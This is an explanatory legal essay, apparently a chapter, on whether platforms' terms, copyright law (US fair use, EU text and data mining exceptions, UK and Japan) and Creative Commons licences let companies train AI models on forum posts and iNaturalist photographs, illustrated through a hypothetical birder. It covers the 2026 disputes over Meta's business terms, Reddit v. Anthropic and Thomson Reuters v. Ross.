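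### Meta's commercial terms of autumn 2026

Reddit's licence covers what people post on Reddit. In October 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, proposed terms that would have extended to other people's websites. The terms applied to business accounts, including those that manage pages and groups or run advertisements, according to a report by Harvard's journalism publication Nieman Lab, quoted in *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (Heer, 2026). Heer found no way to refuse except deleting the account.

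Under Meta's AI training terms, account holders would have authorised the company to crawl and collect web pages associated with their products or services, along with "any content available through them", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026). Meta could then have used this material to "provide, develop, improve, research, train" its products, according to Cole's *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (2026).

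A clause like this could affect Ana even if she had never used Facebook. Suppose her bird club has a Facebook page and, on its own website, a forum where she posts. The club would have allowed Meta to crawl the forum by keeping the Facebook page. It could not have given Meta copyright permission for Ana's comments unless she had given the club a licence that it could pass on. But Meta would already have copied her comments, and Ana would be unlikely to find out.

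Meta objected to this reading of its terms. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote on 16 October that the purpose was to get accurate information about products for sale, "not about scraping news sites" (The Free Speech Center, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*, 2026). That may well have been the purpose, but the clause was far broader than a product catalogue requires, and Meta could later have relied on its wording whatever the original intention.

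Meta changed the wording the same day, removing "train" and limiting the permitted uses to "advertising and business products" (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*). Lawyers told Nieman Lab that the new version still allowed broad scraping and might override robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may fetch from a website (Heer, 2026, *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*). If "develop" and "improve" remain in the terms, Meta can also argue that training a model to write advertisements improves an advertising product.

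Opponents then turned to courts and regulators. On 23 October Meta postponed the start date from 30 October to 20 November. On 28 October the Oslo District Court suspended the terms in Norway until a final ruling. EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026) reports that ten media companies brought the case, and Cole puts the number supporting it at 180. The chair of the Norwegian publishers' association, which was on the winning side, said that in issuing the temporary order the court had agreed that Meta was dominant in its market and that the terms were unreasonable. A Brazilian court also issued a preliminary injunction, and on 5 November Meta paused the terms indefinitely.

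The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on 30 October into whether Meta has a dominant position in a UK market and, if so, whether it abused that position by imposing unfair terms (CMA, 2026). The CMA has made no finding and expects its first round of evidence gathering to last until January 2027.

Despite the pause, Meta can still crawl advertisers' sites, including for training, under the advertising terms already in force (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*). The British inquiry could reach these terms, because it covers Meta's existing terms as well as the proposed revisions (CMA, 2026, *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms*).

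Heer suggests that the proposed terms would have protected Meta if fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, turned out not to cover training. Maria Pallante, head of the Association of American Publishers, was among the critics who saw the proposal as an implicit acknowledgement that Meta needed permission. Heer's explanation is more plausible, because a careful company may seek permission it believes unnecessary in case a court disagrees.

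Competition law gave the publishers a way to challenge terms they could not negotiate, which contract law had not. They had the support of trade associations, lawyers and politicians, and the pause came three weeks after the first report. People who post on Facebook and Instagram have no comparable organisation, and Meta can already train on their public posts, although those in the EU and UK can file an objection. Competition law also offers little protection on small platforms, because a site with no dominant position could impose the same clause on the theory that anyone who dislikes it can go elsewhere.

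### Whether the terms bind a scraper

The companies discussed so far had a contract with someone, but a scraper may not have agreed to any terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, Meta sued Bright Data, which sells scraped data, for collecting public pages from Facebook and Instagram. Judge Edward Chen of the federal court for Northern California ruled for Bright Data in January 2024. According to Walker's *Bright Data v Meta 2026*, the judge held that Meta's terms bound only logged-in users. A company that never logs in can therefore collect public pages without breaking those terms. Another platform might draft its terms to cover every visitor, but it would still have to prove that the visitor accepted them.

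Even a scraper that did accept the terms can argue that federal copyright law displaces the platform's claims under state law, an effect lawyers call preemption. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, decided in the same district in May 2024, Judge William Alsup dismissed X's claims over the copying and sale of public posts on X, formerly Twitter, on this ground. He dismissed the remaining claims, over access to X's computers, because the company had not adequately alleged any harm, such as impaired servers.

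The judge reasoned that X has no right under copyright law to stop others from copying its users' posts, because the users own them and X has only a non-exclusive licence. Congress gave that right to authors and limited it, for instance through fair use. If X could ban copying through its terms, it would gain something like its own copyright in millions of other people's works, without those limits.

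### *Reddit v. Anthropic*

Reddit's case against Anthropic tests whether a platform can avoid this result. Reddit sued in a San Francisco state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped its users' posts without authorisation to train its chatbot, Claude. It made five claims, all under Californian law and none for copyright infringement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July, but in March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson granted Reddit's request to send it back.

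Her decision applied a two-part test. Federal copyright law displaces a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claimed right is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. She found that Reddit's posts met the first condition. For the second, she checked whether each claim had an "extra element" that made it different in kind from a complaint about copying. The table draws on *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

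| Claim | What it means here | The extra element |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic broke Reddit's user agreement | The agreement restricts methods of access and protects Reddit's systems |
| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic unfairly profited at Reddit's expense | Anthropic allegedly bypassed technical safeguards |
| Trespass to chattels | Anthropic interfered with Reddit's property, its servers | The same alleged bypassing |
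| Tortious interference with contract | Anthropic disrupted Reddit's contracts with its users | Those contracts oblige Reddit to protect users' privacy |
| Unfair competition | Anthropic used unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Anthropic allegedly claimed to obey robots.txt while ignoring it |

Anthropic's answer resembled Judge Alsup's reasoning. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025), Anthropic called the allegation a "quintessential" copyright claim. It argued that because Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts, Reddit had recast the claim as one of contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs). A Reddit spokesperson replied that the case was about the breach of its terms and disregard for its users' privacy rights, not copyright.

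The choice of court matters because it is tied to whether contract or copyright law applies. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. If Reddit can prove that Anthropic accepted its terms and broke them, it may not matter how a court would judge the training under copyright law.

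Reddit won only a ruling on which court should hear its case against Anthropic. The judge wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but she relied on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called Reddit's contract theory "an allegation of a bargain". Federal courts also resolve doubts about their jurisdiction in favour of sending a case back to state court, so Anthropic started at a disadvantage. The case returned to San Francisco Superior Court, and Rijo's September 2026 account describes no ruling on whether Anthropic did anything wrong.

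Judge Alsup decided whether X had a valid claim, and asked whether enforcing its terms would conflict with the purposes of copyright law, whereas Judge Thompson decided whether Reddit's claims were in substance copyright claims. Neither ruling binds the state court, where Anthropic can still raise Judge Alsup's argument in its defence.

Reddit also has better facts than X had, at least on paper. Overloading servers, evading safeguards and making a false public statement would be wrongs even if nobody had copied any copyrighted text. Compensation for strain on the servers fits Reddit's theory well, but it will have difficulty claiming the value of the posts as training material, because that looks much more like the licence fee a copyright owner would claim.

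The extra-element test also has a weakness. Every contract claim involves a promise, which copyright infringement does not, so a court that counts the promise as the extra element will never find a contract claim preempted. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York refused to treat the promise as enough in *ML Genius v. Google*. Genius, a site where users transcribe song lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was really about copying and was therefore preempted. Reddit is trying to avoid that result by relying on servers and privacy.

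A platform needs a different legal theory against a scraper that never visits it. In October 2025 Reddit sued SerpApi, other scraping companies and the AI search firm Perplexity in a federal court in New York, alleging that the scrapers had taken its posts from Google's search results. Its main claim relies on a US law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, which does not require a contract. According to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*, the judge let most of the suit proceed in the summer of 2026, but Reddit has yet to prove its allegations.

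### Where the platform and its users part

Reddit presents these lawsuits as a defence of its users as well as itself. In the New York complaint, as quoted by SDNY Blog, it says it forbids commercial use without an agreement that protects "Reddit and its users' rights". This is a fair point about privacy, because Reddit notifies its licensees, but not unlicensed scrapers, when a user deletes a post.

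Ana's and Reddit's interests can conflict over training itself. If Ana doesn't want any company to train on her comment, a win for Reddit may not help her, because Anthropic could settle by buying a licence like Google's. Anthropic could then train on her comment with Reddit's approval, and Reddit would keep the fee. Ana is not a party to the case, and Reddit does not need to ask her before settling it.

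Ana might instead want her explanation to reach as many people as possible, since she wrote it to help beginners, and Reddit's restrictions would then work against her. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) argues that the New York suit threatens the open web at a time when companies are charging for access to public pages. Some contributors will share that worry, since a rule strong enough to stop an AI company could also stop an archive or a university researcher. Because Reddit's licence is non-exclusive, Ana can publish the same words on her own site and let anyone use them. But she can't license the discussion around them, because other people wrote it.

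A win for Anthropic would not give Ana control either. Reddit could not use its terms to stop the copying, and only the copyright owner could object. Ana would own any copyright in her comment, but she would have to show that a few sentences about a bird's legs are protected, that Anthropic copied them, and that it needed her permission.

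## When copyright law allows training without permission

Copyright gives authors control over copies of their original expression, such as the wording of an essay or the composition of a picture. It arises automatically when someone creates the work. It does not cover facts or ideas, so a developer might need Ana's permission to copy the wording of her post but not the facts in it.

### What Ana owns

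Her photograph has the clearest claim to copyright, because she chose the angle, the framing and when to press the shutter, and courts in the United States and the EU accept such choices as sufficient. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Painer* (2011) that copyright can cover even a routine portrait of a child. Copyright in camera-trap pictures is more doubtful, because a passing animal triggers the camera with nobody behind it.

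The date and place are facts, which nobody owns. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991) the US Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in the names and numbers in its directory, however much work it had put into collecting them. The same reasoning applies to Ana's record of a chiffchaff in a particular wood. EU law gives whoever invested in a database, usually the platform, a separate right to stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. Ana therefore has almost no copyright claim over a model like iNaturalist's Geomodel, which the site trains on where people have seen each species.

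The comment is a harder case because nobody can own the fact that chiffchaffs usually have darker legs than willow warblers. If there are only a few ways to state a fact, American courts also refuse to protect the wording, under a rule called merger. Copyright therefore probably wouldn't protect "Chiffchaff, because of the dark legs". It probably would protect a paragraph in which Ana explains how mud and poor light can mislead a beginner, because another birder would have written it differently.

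A recent American ruling on equally dry material supports her. Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, summarises the points of law in court opinions in headnotes placed above them. Its editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters and generally follow the court's own language. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, used thousands of headnotes to train a competing search tool. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia that the headnotes at issue were original enough for copyright. If an editor's summary of a judge's point qualifies, an explanation in Ana's own words probably does too. Critics of the ruling include the writers' group Authors Alliance, whose *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court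 misapplied the merger doctrine.

Lawyers call the copyright protection for factual writing "thin" because it covers little beyond near-exact copying. A chatbot that explains leg colour in new words copies nothing that Ana owns. But the copy of her comment in a training dataset is usually exact, so training might still infringe her copyright.

A discussion thread has no single owner. Under US law, people are joint authors only if they intend to merge their contributions into one work, and people commenting in a thread rarely do, so each person owns their own comments. A developer who copies a thread by 12 people has copied the work of 12 authors, none of whom can give permission for the others.

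### Why training raises a copyright question

A birder can learn from Ana's comment without copying it, but a developer copies it, usually several times, to train a model. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that training normally requires copying content into a dataset, formatting it and processing it, which is illegal unless the owner has agreed or an exception applies. This is true even if the finished model never repeats a word of the comment. Courts disagree on whether the model itself also contains a copy.

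The exceptions matter most to a company that scrapes the page, because one that buys access from Reddit can rely on Reddit's licence.

### Fair use in the United States

American law has no specific rule on AI training. Judges decide whether it is fair use by weighing four factors listed in the Copyright Act. They follow no fixed formula, and a use can be fair even if one factor counts against it.

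| Factor | How it applies to training on Ana's comment |
|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Helps the developer if training counts as a new purpose; a commercial aim weighs against it |
| Nature of the work | Helps the developer, because the comment is mostly factual and already public |
| Amount used | Weighs against the developer, which copies the whole comment, unless its purpose requires that |
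| Effect on the work's market or value | Probably helps the developer, because Ana was not selling the comment |

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to language models in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that downloading more than seven million pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, but only because they had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

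The ruling against Ross is the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. It binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California and New York, where authors and publishers have brought most of the major cases.

These judges disagreed about whether training served a new purpose. Judge Alsup called it "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it put the books to a very different use from reading them. Ross made a similar argument, since its customers saw only passages from public court opinions, not the headnotes. But *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the appeals court found Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law.

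For Ana, much depends on how broadly a judge describes the AI's purpose. A general chatbot that writes software and translates letters has a very different purpose from her comment. But if someone asks it how to recognise a chiffchaff, its answer serves the same purpose as her comment. A company that trained a bird identification assistant on iNaturalist comments and advertised it as a replacement for the site would be in a position much like Ross's.

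The appeals court also rejected two arguments that scrapers might use. Ross said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but Brinsa reports that the court treated each headnote as a complete work. A developer therefore could not excuse copying Ana's entire comment by pointing out how little of the forum it had taken. Ross had also chosen headnotes because they were convenient, although it could have written its training questions from ten million public court opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Developers of general models have a stronger argument on this point, since no stock of free text matches the breadth of the web.

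Ross's product was not generative, and the court described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The ruling therefore does not decide the cases about chatbots, although authors can use it to argue about purpose.

### What harm counts

Books and comments differ most on the fourth factor. A novelist can show falling sales, but Ana gave her explanation away and might instead lose readers, credit or conversation with other birders. These losses matter to her, but they are hard to present as market harm.

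A model could harm an author by reproducing their work. In *Kadrey*, even tests designed to extract text got the model to produce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Fifty words is a tiny part of a 90,000-word novel, but it could be the whole of Ana's comment. A court that applied the same limit to short contributions would miss the most serious kind of copying, which is reproduction of the whole work.

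Judge Chhabria was more concerned about dilution, in which a model trained on books produces so many competing books that people buy fewer human-written ones. Judge Alsup rejected this theory and compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce more competing authors. Judge Chhabria replied that a single company can use a model to produce far more competing works than any group of schoolchildren could. Dilution is a serious argument for romance novelists, but it helps Ana very little unless courts treat a loss of visitors or contributors as harm to the value of a comment.

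Copyright owners can also argue that unlicensed training deprives them of licence fees, and Reddit's sales of access to its users' posts suggest that a market exists. Both San Francisco judges rejected this argument as circular, because the fee is owed only if training requires permission. Judge Stephanos Bibas accepted it in February 2025 in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, which revised his own 2023 ruling. He wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag, 2025).

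*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) overstates the appeals court's decision by presenting it as a general rule that training is not fair use wherever people can license the material. When Judge Montgomery-Reeves summarised her decision, she relied on Ross's plan to compete directly with Westlaw by using the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Even a rule like the one Mills describes would mainly help platforms, because AI companies buy access to millions of posts at once and nobody is offering to buy Ana's comment alone.

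Two pending cases may clarify how copyright law treats training on short texts. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers accuse Anthropic of infringing copyright in the lyrics to 499 songs. The judge appeared open to the fair use defence at a hearing in October 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" at another hearing on 30 October. Lyrics are closer in length to comments than books are, but they are more creative than comments, and their owners regularly sell licences for them.

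As of 2 November, the court had not ruled on fair use in the New York Times's case against OpenAI, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The US government has filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence. On 29 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief arguing that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Its position is notable because it depends on volunteers' contributions, although it does not speak for every volunteer.

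### Why contributors rarely sue

Even if training on Ana's comment were infringement, she would have little reason to sue in the United States. The author of an American work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing. Foreign authors are exempt from this requirement, but to claim statutory damages or legal fees, any author generally must have registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Statutory damages start at $750 per work and require no proof of loss. Without them, Ana could claim only her actual loss and any profit the company made from her comment, and both are probably close to nothing.

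Almost nobody registers forum comments. The Copyright Office lets an author register up to 50 short online texts together, but each must contain at least 50 words. A 60-token comment has about 45 words, so it would usually be too short. Authors can also bring small claims to a tribunal called the Copyright Claims Board, but a company can refuse to take part.

A class action can spread the cost of a lawsuit among many authors. In *Bartz*, the claims over pirated books settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before fees. Mills reports that a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. But it covered only books registered in time, and it ended the case before an appeals court could review Judge Alsup's view of training.

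Ana's position also differs from those authors' because a scraper finds her comment on a public page rather than in a pirate library. How the scraper got the comment could still matter if it evaded a block or used a false account. Ross's staff had tried to get into Westlaw with other people's credentials, and the appeals court said this counted against Ross to the extent that good faith still matters in fair use.

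### The two exceptions in the European Union

EU law applies narrower tests than fair use. A 2019 directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Both apply only to works that whoever does the mining can lawfully access, which normally includes a comment on an open web page.

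Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research. Authors cannot opt out, and contract terms that forbid such copying are unenforceable. A university can therefore mine Ana's comment for research even if she or the platform objects. The exception does not cover a research group if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

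Article 4 applies to everyone else, including commercial developers. It allows mining for any purpose unless the rightholder has reserved that use. For online works, the reservation generally has to be in a form that software can read. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations (Lawenda, 2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*). If neither Ana nor anyone acting for her has reserved the use, and training counts as mining, a developer can train on her comment without asking or paying.

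A German case shows that both exceptions can cover the same copying. LAION, a non-profit organisation, downloaded a preview of Robert Kneschke's photograph from a photo agency's website to check whether its description matched. It then added the link and description to a free dataset of nearly six billion image-text pairs. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that the research exception covered this copying, even though companies could later use the dataset commercially. Hamburg's higher court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that the general exception applied too, because the agency had written its ban on automated use in ordinary language that software could not reliably interpret in 2021. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

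The same reasoning could apply to Ana's bird. A non-profit could rely on Article 3 to build a dataset over her objection and then publish it. A company that downloaded the pictures to train a commercial model would be making new copies, so it would need to rely on Article 4 and respect any reservation. But the reservation might be missing from the dataset by then.

The Hamburg courts considered copying before training but did not decide what happens if a model retains the work. The Munich Regional Court addressed that question in November 2025, in a case that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court held that the model's weights contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exceptions did not cover them, because keeping a work inside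 a model goes beyond analysing it. The ruling, which was open to appeal, would help Ana only if a model had memorised her comment. Models are much less likely to memorise a forum comment than a famous song, and no organisation like GEMA represents people who write forum answers.

The Court of Justice may settle how the exceptions apply to training in *Like Company v. Google*, the Court's first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued after Google's chatbot answered a question about one of its articles. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, the publisher argues that the exception does not cover training that causes economic harm and has no scientific purpose, while Google says that its model does not store articles. The argument about scientific purpose is weak because Article 4 does not require one.

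In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026), the Court's adviser on the case, recommended on 3 November that the Court leave the training questions unanswered, because nothing suggested that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway but warned that some of his views were provisional. He considers that training involves reproducing works but that the general exception can cover it. International law does not allow copyright exceptions to conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably harm their owners, and in his view applying the exception to training does neither.

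His opinion is less favourable to retrieval. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports his view that using publishers' articles to answer questions may infringe their rights. Those publishers have a special right over journalistic publications. It does not cover forum comments, so Ana would have to rely on ordinary copyright. The opinion does not bind the Court. Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025) gave 2027 as the earliest likely date for a judgment.

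### The United Kingdom and Japan

The UK allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. A company that trained a commercial model there on Ana's comment would normally need a licence, but it could avoid British law on copying by training abroad. Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI for lack of evidence that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy, because the model did not store the pictures. The government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out in December 2024, but backed away after strong opposition from artists.

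Japan is much more permissive. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed people to use works for purposes other than enjoying the ideas or feelings expressed in them, and it lists data analysis as an example. The rule covers commercial training and gives authors no general right to opt out. It does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Government guidance from 2024 also excludes training meant to make a model reproduce the expression in particular works. Neither limit is likely to protect an ordinary comment from general training.

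### The case for each side

Developers argue that they copy works to analyse them, not to read or distribute them. This is persuasive for the fact about leg colour, which anyone may learn and repeat, but less so for Ana's wording, because a language model also learns how people explain things. Authors can also reply that the *Ross* court looked at the product Ross was building and did not treat analysis as a sufficient purpose on its own.

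Some supporters of fair use worry less about AI companies than about others who rely on it. Masnick (2026), in *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, argues that a ruling against training would also threaten search engines, book scanning and academic text mining. But courts can distinguish these uses. Google's book search helped readers find books, whereas Ross wanted lawyers to stop using Westlaw. Still, a small research group may be unable to afford a lawsuit to prove that its use is fair, which is a good reason to prefer an explicit research exception like the EU's.

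Authors object to having to opt out at all. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony's AI research division point out in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) that copyright normally requires anyone who wants to use a work to ask first. They add that opting out has no effect once a developer has trained a model on the work. Developers can answer that copyright has always permitted some uses without asking, such as quotation, and that text and data mining may be another. That answer supports having an exception, but not one that applies unless contributors reserve their rights, which few of them know about or can do themselves.

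Authors also say it is unfair for companies to profit from work they did not pay for. Developers reply that copyright does not entitle an author to a share of every profit her work makes possible, and that a teacher who learns from a book owes its author nothing extra. The reply is right about the law, but it is less convincing about fairness when the same companies pay Reddit for access. If courts required licences, companies could deal far more easily with a few large platforms than with millions of contributors, so people like Ana might still receive nothing.

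## What choosing a licence can and cannot prevent

Ana is unlikely to sue anyone, but she can change the licence on her photograph in a few clicks. If she offers no licence, the photograph is "all rights reserved", the default for every new work under copyright. Other people then need her permission for any use that the law does not already allow. A public licence gives that permission in advance, and iNaturalist uses the standard licences that Creative Commons, a non-profit, has published since 2002.

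Creative Commons builds six licences from four conditions. All six require credit, and the letters in a name such as CC BY-NC show which conditions apply. Creative Commons also offers CC0, a declaration Ana can use to give up her rights in the picture. Anyone may then use it for any purpose without naming her.

The last column of this table follows a Creative Commons primer on AI training. It describes what a cautious developer would do to meet each condition, even where the law might not require it.

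| Condition | What it asks of anyone who reuses the picture | What following it would mean in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution (BY) | Credit Ana | Link to the source of the dataset, or to the work itself if the system retrieves it for an answer |
| Share-alike (SA) | Publish any adaptation under the same licence | Publish a model or outputs based on the work under the same licence |
| Non-commercial (NC) | Make no commercial use of it | Avoid commercial gain at every stage, from copying the data to sharing the model |
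| No derivatives (ND) | Publish no adapted version | Leave the work out of the training data |

### Who has to follow the conditions

A licence gives permission, so its conditions bind only people who need that permission. Under version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, "this Public License does not apply" where an exception or limitation covers someone's use. If training on Ana's photograph is fair use in the United States, or comes within the EU's text and data mining exception, a company can ignore her non-commercial condition, just as it could ignore "all rights reserved".

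Anyone who does need permission has to follow the licence's conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had copied model railway software without giving the credit its licence required. A US appeals court held that ignoring such a condition could be copyright infringement, even though the author had given the software away.

In May 2025 Creative Commons (2025) advised that using a stricter licence to prevent AI training "is not an effective approach", because copyright law often allows the training anyway. A stricter licence can also stop uses the author would welcome, such as a translation. Creative Commons reviewed its general advice in September 2026, in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, and left it largely unchanged. The advice suits the organisation's purpose of promoting sharing, but the reasoning is sound wherever a copyright exception clearly allows the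 training.

The reasoning is weaker where the exception is in doubt. Ross Intelligence lost its fair use defence in September 2026 and, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026), planned to ask the full appeals court to reconsider. A company in Ross's position needs permission, and the licence determines whether it has any. If Ana had chosen CC BY, the company could lawfully train on her picture as long as it gave any credit the licence required. CC BY-NC would not have stopped the company from training on the picture, but the training would have infringed her copyright and she would have kept her claim.

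According to the Creative Commons primer, the credit, share-alike and no-derivatives conditions apply only when somebody publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. A company could therefore copy Ana's CC BY photograph into a private dataset and train a model on it without crediting her, as long as it didn't publish the photograph or anything adapted from it. The non-commercial condition covers every use that needs permission, including copying, so it is the only one of the four conditions likely to affect private training.

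Whether a use is "non-commercial" depends on its purpose, not on who the user is. The licence defines the term as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". A university can therefore train a research model on Ana's CC BY-NC photograph, but it would have trouble justifying training a model it planned to sell. If it published the weights for free and a company built a product on them, Ana's non-commercial condition would apply to the company only if the weights contained a copy or an adaptation of her photograph, and courts disagree about whether weights do.

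The condition is also a poor guide to what a contributor finds acceptable. In the forum thread he started, Jakob quoted a Smithsonian Magazine article about Deep Learning Analytics, a start-up that had used iNaturalist data under a contract with the US Department of Defense. It aimed to build an app, BioThreat ID, to help the military identify dangerous species such as vipers. A member might object strongly to this and accept a commercial field guide, but no Creative Commons licence mentions military use or has a condition about AI.

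Ana can loosen her licence at any time, but Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. She can stop offering a picture under one, but she cannot withdraw the permission from people who already rely on it. Under version 4.0, everyone who receives a copy of the work also receives the licence directly from her. If a researcher downloads her photograph under CC BY before she changes the setting and passes it to a company two years after the change, the company can still use it on the old terms. Someone who breaks the conditions loses the permission, but gets it back automatically by correcting the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

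### The settings on iNaturalist

Ana's photograph on iNaturalist has a licence even if she has never opened the settings page. The default is CC BY-NC, which the site chose so that scientists and resource managers could use people's contributions without infringing copyright, according to an iNaturalist help page last modified in July 2024. Because the licence is a default, it doesn't reveal much about her wishes. Yet Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) notes that people often interpret a Creative Commons licence as permission to use a work for AI.

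A user pointed out in *Copyright protection for uploaded images* that iNaturalist has separate licence settings for observations, photographs and sounds. Ana can change her defaults or the licence on a single item. The observation setting is the strangest, since it applies largely to facts. iNaturalist says it is not entirely clear that a person can license an observation, but it assumes so because an observation may include a written description.

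The observation setting still has a practical effect, because iNaturalist and its partners act on it. GBIF, the biodiversity clearinghouse, accepts only material under CC0, CC BY or CC BY-NC. If Ana changes her observations to "all rights reserved", scientists who rely on GBIF will stop receiving new records from her, whether or not copyright protects a date and a place. If she instead restricted only the photograph, the record could still go to GBIF, but the picture would stay out of Amazon's open dataset, which AWS describes as a collection of licensed images.

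iNaturalist has reasons to discourage this. Amazon pays to store the open dataset, and in a 2021 appeal for members to license their photographs, iNaturalist wrote that it had recently been paying Amazon over $10,000 a month for storage. It encouraged people to go further than the default and choose CC BY or CC0, partly because Wikipedia does not accept pictures with a non-commercial condition. Its 2024 help page advises against anything stricter than the default, except for people who make part of their living from selling photographs. That advice is reasonable for someone who wants her pictures to help science, but it doesn't address a member whose main worry is AI.

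No licence setting covers comments, and in 2026 members were still debating which licence applied. In *Comment licensing*, one member thought a comment took the licence of the observation it appeared under. Another thought later comments by other people fell outside that licence. A third suggested that anyone worried about keeping control of a comment should not post it.

Under iNaturalist's July 2023 *Terms of Use*, "Content" includes text, and members agree to license their content under CC BY-NC "unless you specify otherwise when you post". On that wording, Ana's explanation of leg colour is fairly clearly available under CC BY-NC, whoever owns the observation. She could perhaps specify otherwise by ending the comment with "all rights reserved" when she posts it, since the clause does not require her to use a setting, but software that collects comments would probably overlook the notice.

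### iNaturalist's ban and Amazon's dataset

iNaturalist has also tried to restrict AI training through its terms. A member quoted the clause in *Can I use iNaturalist AWS Open Data to train commercial AI model?*: "Users may not use any iNaturalist data for training artificial intelligence", or similar systems, "for commercial purposes". The clause does not appear in the July 2023 terms, which staff last edited on 8 July 2024, so iNaturalist must have added it after that date.

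The developer who started the thread wanted to recognise European animals in drone photographs. He asked only about CC0 and CC BY photographs, whose owners had already allowed commercial use. The ban adds less for the many photographs under CC BY-NC, because that licence already does not give permission for commercial training.

Whether the ban extends to the copy on Amazon depends on what the contract covers. The July 2023 terms apply to the "Platform", which they define as the site, its apps, its programming interface and all content available "at or through" them. A company that downloads files from Amazon has not used iNaturalist's website, and this supports the members who thought that only the licences applied. So does the dataset's notice, which a member quoted in Jakob's thread as saying that the licence on a photograph "dictates how the photo can be used". But the same photographs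 are available through the website, and the phrase "any iNaturalist data" is broad enough to include a copy held elsewhere.

iNaturalist would have a problem with either reading. If the ban covers only people who collect data from its own site, it is an ordinary rule about access, but a company can avoid it by going to Amazon. If the ban follows the data everywhere, it forbids what a photographer who chose CC0 has expressly allowed. Creative Commons does not let anyone present a work as CC-licensed after adding restrictions that limit the licence's permissions. iNaturalist could reply that it has restricted its users and not the photographs, but this returns it to the narrower reading.

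The narrower reading is more likely to succeed in court, because the broader one would face the objections about acceptance and ownership that defeated Meta and X in their cases against Bright Data. A developer with an iNaturalist account takes a larger risk than one without, because he has agreed to the terms and clearly read them.
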